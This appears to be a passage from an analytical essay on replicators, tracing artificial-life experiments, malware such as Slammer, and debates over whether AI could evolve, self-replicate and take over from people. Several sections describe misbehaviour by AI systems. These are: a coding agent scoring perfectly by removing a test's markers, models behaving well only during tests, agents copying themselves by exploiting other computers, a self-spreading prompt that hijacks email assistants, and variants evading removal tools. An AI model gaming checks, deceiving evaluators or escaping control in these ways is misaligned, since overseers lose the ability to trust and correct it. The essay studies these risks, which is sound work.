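Replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs, and about as often without random mutation. Lucky starting conditions rarely explained these takeovers, since only three of 1,000 runs had one within 128 epochs. Even a working replicator added at the start took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. A single replicator is easily lost because the programs it meets can overwrite it.

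The first replicator to appear did not always prevail. In one run the team traced in detail, a replicator appeared at epoch 2,355 but could not tolerate zeros. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators later took over. The team also ran programs of 16 characters on a simulated Z80, a real processor design. The early replicators in those runs copied two characters at a time and often formed communities of several types. Replicators that used an instruction for copying whole blocks of memory eventually replaced them.

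The Z80 result looks like a faster replicator displacing a slower one, although the team did not report how fast either one adapted. The newcomers did not need the older replicators as hosts, so this was ordinary competition. The original takeover of random code is even weaker evidence, because the replicators displaced something that could not replicate, as in Chen and Nowak's model of prelife.

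No replicators arose from random code in billions of executions in SUBLEQ, a language with only one kind of instruction. The shortest replicator the team could write in it was 60 characters long. None arose in a variant that allows a replicator of 25 characters, either. When the team inserted a replicator by hand, its copies often took over quickly. Replicators can therefore be rare even where they would spread easily, because they seldom arise.

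Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, revised this conclusion using a test that recognises a replicator before it spreads. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Entirely random strings took 29 million, while random strings in which about half the characters were instructions took only 450,000. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had also found self-replicating programs by random search, in another language.

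A replicator still needs programs to interact in order to spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions that combined pieces of code from too many sources, replicators still appeared but did not take over. The conditions for a new replicator to arise thus differ from those for it to gain control, a distinction that Dawkins's original claim does not make.

### Core War and language models

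Ray called ordinary computers' machine code "brittle", meaning that almost any random change produces a program that does not work. He kept Tierra's instruction set small to avoid this. By his count, some versions of Redcode, the language of the 1984 game Core War, have about 10¹¹ different instructions once the numbers attached to each are included. In Core War, programs called warriors share a simulated memory, and each wins by making the others crash.

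Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model in place of random mutation. They gave it a warrior's code, asked for changes that might improve it, and kept the versions that performed best. In one experiment, they evolved a separate warrior to fight each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors defeated or tied with 96% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 28% on average.

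In another experiment, each new warrior had to compete with all its predecessors. Over successive rounds, the warriors did better against human-written opponents that had played no part in their evolution. Warriors from separate runs came to behave similarly, though their code remained different. One warrior from these experiments beat or tied with 85% of the human-written ones.

This experiment doesn't test whether the faster side wins, because the older warriors never changed. The researchers' software also chose which warriors to keep, so the process was closer to domestication than to natural selection. But the experiment shows that brittle code can evolve when something proposes sensible changes. A replicator with such a source of variation could adapt faster without copying itself faster or making more errors.

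### Worms and viruses on real computers

Programs in Tierra and Core War run only on simulated machines, so a real computer treats them as data. Ray chose this arrangement partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might be hard to eradicate. Computer viruses and worms do run on real machines. Viruses attach themselves to other programs or files, and worms spread across networks by themselves. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, dates the first virus in general circulation to 1986. Two brothers in Pakistan wrote the virus, which became known as Brain.

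The worm Slammer shows how quickly such programs can spread. It began infecting computers on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The San Diego Supercomputer Center put the total infected at more than 75,000. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but according to Paxson, Savage and colleagues, it disrupted finance, transport and government too quickly for people to intervene.

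A human generation of 27 years contains about 100 million periods of 8.5 seconds. Slammer therefore copies faster than every other replicator in these cases. But its copies were identical, so its rate of adaptation was zero. It could infect only machines with one particular flaw, a tiny share of all those on the internet, and it could not evolve a way into the rest. Nor could it adapt once people had corrected the flaw and blocked its traffic.

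Malware, or harmful software, has changed greatly since Brain, but mostly because people have rewritten it. Some malware alters its own code as it spreads. Ször, Iliopoulos and Adami explain that these changes leave the program's core functions intact. They can hide it from software that looks for known code patterns, but they don't give it new abilities. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011) cites an earlier review by Eugene Spafford that also found no functional evolution in computer viruses. A likely reason is that small changes easily break machine code.

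Malware has captured computing time, data and money, but it has never taken general control of the machines it runs on. One reason is probably that it depends on human authors. They and the people who defend against malware work at similar speeds, so neither side has adapted much faster than the other, as bacteria do compared with animals. Defenders can also do things that an animal's genes can't, such as disconnecting an infected machine, erasing its memory and restoring a clean copy. They can send one fix to millions of machines, whereas a resistance gene has to spread through generations of offspring.

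This record is only partly reassuring, because it is weak evidence about malware that could improve itself. *Darwin Inside the Machines* predicts that evolving malware would quickly defeat software that recognises viruses by their behaviour. That is a theoretical argument, and surviving on defended networks is harder than winning a game of Core War. But language models can now suggest working changes to code, which removes part of the obstacle Ray described. Kumar and colleagues note that malicious hackers have begun to use these models, and propose using similar methods to find weaknesses before attackers do. If attackers and defenders both adapt faster, neither side necessarily gains a lead. However, an AI agent able to copy itself could spread like a worm and also generate useful variations of itself.

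### The four questions

1. *Was the winner adapting faster, and by how much?* Nobody has shown that it was. Tierra's parasites had less code to copy, but their hosts evolved ways to defeat them. Slammer doubled in seconds without adapting at all, while the people who stopped it could change their methods.

2. *What did it come to control?* In Tierra, parasites captured their hosts' copying routines, and hyper-parasites captured the parasites' processors. Replicators displaced random code in *Computational Life*, and later replicators displaced some of the earlier ones. Malware captures the resources of individual machines, usually until someone removes it.

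3. *Was speed the cause, or was it fidelity, range of variation, foresight or dependence?* Copying speed explains the first success of Tierra's parasites and of Slammer. Dependence explains how hyper-parasites could turn the parasites' processors to their own use. A narrow range of useful variations halted the growth of complexity in Tierra and keeps malware from evolving by itself. Foresight has driven both the improvement of malware and the defence against it.

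4. *What did the slower side do in return?* Tierra's hosts evolved resistance and then a way to exploit their parasites. People correct flaws, block traffic and restore infected machines, but Slammer had reached most of its possible hosts before they could begin.

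## Artificial intelligence as a possible new replicator

Malware has stayed under human control partly because it depends on people to improve it. AI systems can write and test code, including the code of other AI systems, so they could remove that dependence. Long before such systems existed, several authors predicted that machines would take part in a new takeover, but they disagreed about what would take over from what.

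### Three versions of a takeover by machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec borrowed Cairns-Smith's term "genetic takeover" in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that human culture still depends on biological people, but that machines do more to maintain it each year. In his view, a new genetic takeover will be complete once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. This would be displacement, because DNA would lose its role, just as clay did in Cairns-Smith's theory.

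The writer Tim Tyler calls such an event a memetic takeover. In his view, the machines would carry information that human culture had built up, so memes would displace genes. Human brains copy memes, vary them and choose which versions to pass on. Blackmore argued that when machines do all of this themselves, the information they copy is a third replicator, which she called temes.

In Tyler's version, machines are new hosts for a replicator that has existed for as long as people have imitated one another. In Blackmore's version, both genes and culture could lose. Her version is easier to check against the facts, because we can ask whether people still copy, vary or select any given piece of digital information.

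*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) objects that computers cannot succeed humans unless they copy themselves without any human help and keep getting better at it. This condition is too strict for evolution, since viruses evolve even though they rely on cells to copy them. It makes more sense as a condition for displacement, because a replicator can exploit people but not replace them as long as it needs them to build its hosts.

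### What gets copied, and by whom

People and machines copy several parts of an AI system separately. A language model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An AI agent also has code that lets the model operate other programs, and a prompt, which contains written instructions for the model's behavior. All of these parts depend on the ideas that researchers use to design new systems.

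| Possible replicator | Who or what copies it | Where variations come from |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Companies, and anyone who downloads a published model | Further training, or merging several models |
| Agent code | Programmers and coding agents | Edits by people or by AI |
| Prompts and stored memories | Users, companies and agents | Rewriting, and notes that agents add during use |
| Design ideas | Researchers | New experiments, combinations and misunderstandings |

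Design ideas are ordinary culture, because people learn them from one another. The other three are digital files, which computers copy almost perfectly, so the error threshold hardly limits their length and their variations come mostly from changes that people or machines make on purpose.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, showed that prompts can evolve. They gave 20 agents the same language model but differently worded prompts, and set them one arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, agents paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had the language model rewrite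 that survivor's prompt, and gave the new version to a replacement agent.

When errors cost money, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When tokens cost money, average output per problem fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. A model that writes out fewer steps of a long multiplication makes more mistakes, so accuracy fell even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. In eight of the ten runs of the market where tokens cost money, all the final agents descended from a single founder. The agents did not know the rules and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have planned for either market.

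The team also ran a version in which the program removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy rose to 67%, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. If the rise was real, the language model, unlike random mutation, tends to write prompts that improve accuracy whatever the market rewards.

### Does competition between companies amount to natural selection?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that something like this market already exists. AI systems vary, developers base new ones on those that worked, and the successful ones attract more users and imitators. He expects competition between companies and between armies to drive this selection.

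Suppose one company's assistant asks permission before each step and a rival's does not. If the rival's assistant finishes sooner and sells better, other companies will copy it. Assistants will then act with less supervision, even if no customer wanted that. Hendrycks thinks such pressures will favour selfish AIs, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own kind at people's expense.

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains their comparison with domestic animals. People put down dogs that attack humans, or at least don't breed from them, so dogs have become less aggressive. Most house cats choose their own mates, which makes them only partly domesticated. On this view, AI is fully domesticated. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying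 Yet?*, Boudry says that companies, regulators and customers all press for obedient, helpful systems, even annoyingly cautious ones. He and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

Control over reproduction also explained how plants keep their root bacteria useful and how animals do the same with their antibody-producing cells, so Boudry and Friederich are right to emphasise it. But such control does not guarantee the intended result. The program in the market experiment controlled every copy, and its rules still produced agents that were bad at arithmetic. Hendrycks's argument requires only that buyers reward something that tends to come with a harmful trait. It does not show that people would lose the ability to notice the harm and change what they reward.

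### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (April 2026), uses "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, as it did inside Tierra.

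Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell how close a system is to evolving. They would check for five properties:

- it can start new copies of itself;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to those copies;
- something can vary them, such as rewriting or further training;
- some variants do better than others, for example in tests or in the market;
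- it has access to an environment, such as the web, rented computers or robots.

An agent that keeps notes, rewrites its own instructions and browses the web has several of these. But it still depends on a breeder if only its owner can start a new copy.

Müller and colleagues think that some research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to modify one of them, and tests the result. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, so people still decide which agents have descendants. He is right about this example, because the agents vary quickly but are selected by a standard that others have set, like B cells competing for help from T cells.

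Boudry is less convincing on whether breeding for intelligence is safe. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that farmers selected animals for traits that didn't affect how easily people could control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But chess skill is useless outside chess. A system that developers select for writing code, operating computers and persuading people gains abilities that would help it evade control, whether or not it ever uses them that way. This objection doesn't affect Boudry's other point, that greater ability does not by itself create a drive to dominate.

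The two sides also disagree about models whose weights anyone can download. Müller and colleagues say that when thousands of users copy and modify a model, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares these users to the farmers and dog owners who bred animals for centuries without a central plan. He argues that such a variety of breeders should make it less likely that all AIs evolve in one dangerous direction. His argument holds while each user chooses what to copy. Variety offers less protection if even one user releases a system that can copy itself, because its spread then no longer depends on what the other users prefer.

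### Why imperfect control could backfire

Müller and colleagues warn that any attempt to control evolving AI that doesn't completely succeed will favour the variants best able to escape it. Suppose a million copies of a program are running on other people's computers, and 100 of them carry a variation that hides them from a removal tool. The tool deletes 99.9% of the others, leaving about 1,000. The hidden copies have gone from 0.01% of the population to 9%. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the tool runs again, the hidden copies will make up 99% of those left.

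This argument applies only to programs that can multiply again and pass on their variation. Every copy of Slammer was identical, so a tool that worked against it once would have worked equally well a second time.

Boudry accepts the argument but expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, as with malware. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. But malware has depended on people to write its improvements, and a parasite benefits from sparing its host only if it needs a living host to spread, as myxoma virus does. Feral AI would need computers and electricity, so it would have this reason to spare people only while it needed them to supply both.

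### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his case into a comment for *PNAS*, which had published the original paper. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding could go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare failures. For example, a system that fails disastrously once in a million tasks has a 99% chance of passing all of 10,000 tests. If its users then give it 100 million tasks, they should expect about 100 disasters.

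Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs by behaviour for thousands of years without knowing about genes. That is true, but a dog's bad temperament affects only that dog and perhaps its puppies, while a flaw in a model is present in every copy.

Müller and colleagues also argued that deception, whether it evolves or emerges from training, could give AI systems leverage over people. Boudry answers that a language model produces deceptive text because people wrote such text, and that deceiving people has no effect on whether the model is copied. The second claim is too strong, because developers decide which versions to keep partly by testing them, so a version that behaves well only during tests could leave more descendants than one that misbehaves openly. But Boudry is right that this would be evolved deception only if the trait were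 heritable and had spread over many rounds of selection, which nobody has shown.

They also disagreed about how much time remains. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that natural selection had shaped the COVID-19 virus's lineage in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant only that people knew the routes to a new disease and could have regulated them better. Boudry's objection is sound for systems that must evolve every ability from scratch, but it is weaker for AI, which could start out in the wild with abilities its developers gave it. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI.

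### Adaptation without waiting for generations

The HUN-REN Centre argues that AI could evolve faster than living things because it could pass on what it had learned and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. A copy of a trained model has everything the original learned in training, whereas a child has to learn its parents' language from the beginning. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that AI could borrow ready-made parts, as bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages. A language model might predict which abilities it needs, then find and incorporate code that provides them.

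Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, modelled how much difference inherited learning and deliberate search could make. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and only those whose choice suits that generation's conditions reproduce. For example, each of a plant's seeds might suit either wet or dry years. If all the seeds suited wet years, one dry year would end the lineage. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when the share of its seeds that suit wet years equals the chance of a wet year.

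If wet years have probability p and a share f of the seeds suits them, the growth that the lineage loses per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In Lo and Zhao's main example, p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Nearly everyone still has f = 0.4, so they lose about 8% of their growth per generation, but one individual in 10,000 already has f = 0.6. The table shows how long the population takes, on average, to eliminate 99% of the loss.

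| Way of adapting | What happens in each generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Selection alone | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Selection, and inherited learning that closes 10% of the remaining gap in f | 22 |
| Agent-directed | As above, after a search that closes between 0 and 50% of the gap | 6.2 |

Under selection alone, the rare lineage with the right behaviour gains about 8% per generation on the rest. It takes about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population, and about 27 more to reach 90%. By then the average gap is a tenth of its original size, and the loss, which is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, is about a hundredth of what it was.

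With inherited learning, the agents don't have to wait for the rare lineage to spread. The gap shrinks to 90% of its size in each generation, so about 10% of it remains after 22 generations (0.9²² ≈ 0.1). Adding the search closes about a third of the gap per generation on average. If the agents try ten variants each time and keep the best, they need only 3.9 generations to reach the same point.

All three populations have generations of the same length, yet the agent-directed one adapts about 23 times faster than the Darwinian one. Generation time accounts for most of the difference in how fast bacteria and humans evolve, but it is a much weaker guide to the speed of a replicator that can direct its own changes. The factor of 23 is specific to this example. If a tenth of the population had started with the right behaviour, selection alone would have needed only about 54 generations. And if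 learning closed less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation, selection would be faster in the long run.

The model also assumes that every search moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator can recognise the best result. When Lo and Zhao gave the evaluator the wrong target, the agents approached it just as quickly as the right one, and trying more variants got them there sooner. Lo and Zhao cite a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

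Selection can correct such an error, but only slowly. Suppose the evaluator aims for 0.55 when the best value is 0.6. Once the agents reach 0.55, the lineage with the right behaviour has an advantage of only 0.5% per generation, so it needs about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Fast adaptation to a nearly correct target thus weakens selection against the remaining error. Whoever sets the target can therefore influence the result more than whoever adapts fastest.

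### Can AI systems copy themselves yet?

AI systems are increasingly able to copy themselves in tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, found that the best models' success rate in its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025 (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). It cautioned that such attempts were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. These results predate the more capable models of 2026. Müller and colleagues cite later experiments in which AI systems copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but they acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

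An agent that copied its weights exactly, so that every copy behaved alike, would not evolve, just as Slammer did not. None of the widely reported agent incidents of 2026, including the attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is known to have involved copying with inherited variation.

Text can also spread through AI systems without any weights being copied. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024) with a text that made AI email assistants copy it into messages they sent, where other assistants could read it. The researchers wrote the text themselves, and it could spread without adapting.

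Adele Lopez described a less controlled case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). In long conversations with some users, chatbots, especially OpenAI's GPT-4o, took on mystical personas. Some of these users posted texts, often called seeds, that other people could paste into their own chatbots to bring out a similar persona. The persona then has two hosts, the chatbot that generates it and the person who posts the seed.

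This looks like a replicator, but Sperber's objection to memes, that people reconstruct ideas instead of copying them, may apply here too. Two chatbots running the same model may produce similar personas because they had the same training, and the seed may do little more than prompt them. Lopez's examples show that the texts spread, but not that they evolve. A better test would be to change a detail of a seed and see whether the change survives several transfers, and whether some versions spread more than others.

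### Could humans and AI evolve as one unit?

People and AI are separate parties in these arguments. Rainey considers three ways they could instead become parts of a single evolving unit, much as two microbes combined to form the ancestor of animal and plant cells.

The first does not require AI to reproduce. A system that persists for generations, learning from its users and receiving updates, could change which people do well. This would steer human evolution, but only people would reproduce. People and AI would come closer to forming a joint unit if institutions allowed people to have children only in combination with a particular AI system.

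Alternatively, AI lineages could reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people. Each side would then need ways to punish or avoid bad partners, as legumes do. Faster evolution would not necessarily favour the AI, since the Red King effect can give the slower-evolving partner the larger share of the gains.

In the third route, children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey imagines institutions that give each child a copy of the parents' systems, including what those systems have learned. Families and their AI would then vary, reproduce and pass on traits as a unit. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable". Copying the systems would be easy, but it would be much harder to keep the inheritance rule in force for the many generations that selection on families takes, since people now replace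 their devices every few years.

Inheritance through families would also change what makes an AI system successful. Today a system can spread by attracting new users, whether or not its existing users have children. A system that led its users to have 1.5 children each instead of 2 could still become common through sales, but if it passed only from parents to children, it would leave 25% fewer copies per generation than its rivals. The rule would tie the success of AI to human reproduction, as maternal inheritance ties the success of mitochondria to the reproduction of mothers.

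But shared reproduction does not give both partners equal control. Rainey points out that one of the two microbes gave rise to the cell's nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion. Humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and having created AI would not protect them from this. He suggests businesses could be an early example. If a company's routines and decisions were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy that system into new companies. Those companies would then hire and keep people who followed the system's instructions.

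People currently control the copying of AI, as the nucleus controls the copying of mitochondrial DNA. The positions would be reversed if AI systems came to determine which companies, and eventually which people, could reproduce. According to a release from the German science news service idw about a 2025 paper by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship between people and AI.

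### The four questions

1. *Was the winner adapting faster, and by how much?* There is no winner yet. AI systems change much faster than human genes, but people still direct most of the changes, and nobody has measured adaptation in an AI lineage that reproduces by itself. If such a lineage could also direct its own improvement, its generation time would be a poor guide to its speed.

2. *What did it come to control?* AI already influences what people do, but it has not displaced genes or culture. A system that copied itself without permission could capture computers, electricity and money. Displacement would require machines that could also build and maintain their own hardware, as Moravec expected.

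3. *Was speed the cause, or was it fidelity, range of variation, foresight or dependence?* Today's outcome is best explained by dependence, because AI needs people to copy it and keep it running. Copies are almost exact and the range of possible variations is enormous, so neither is likely to hold AI back. If AI did gain control by predicting which changes would work, foresight would be at least as important a cause as speed.

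4. *What did the slower side do in return?* People choose which systems to copy, retrain those that misbehave and can withdraw them. This is domestication, and it works as long as people can recognise harmful variants and stop them from reproducing. If some could reproduce anyway, incomplete attempts to remove them would favour those that were hardest to find.
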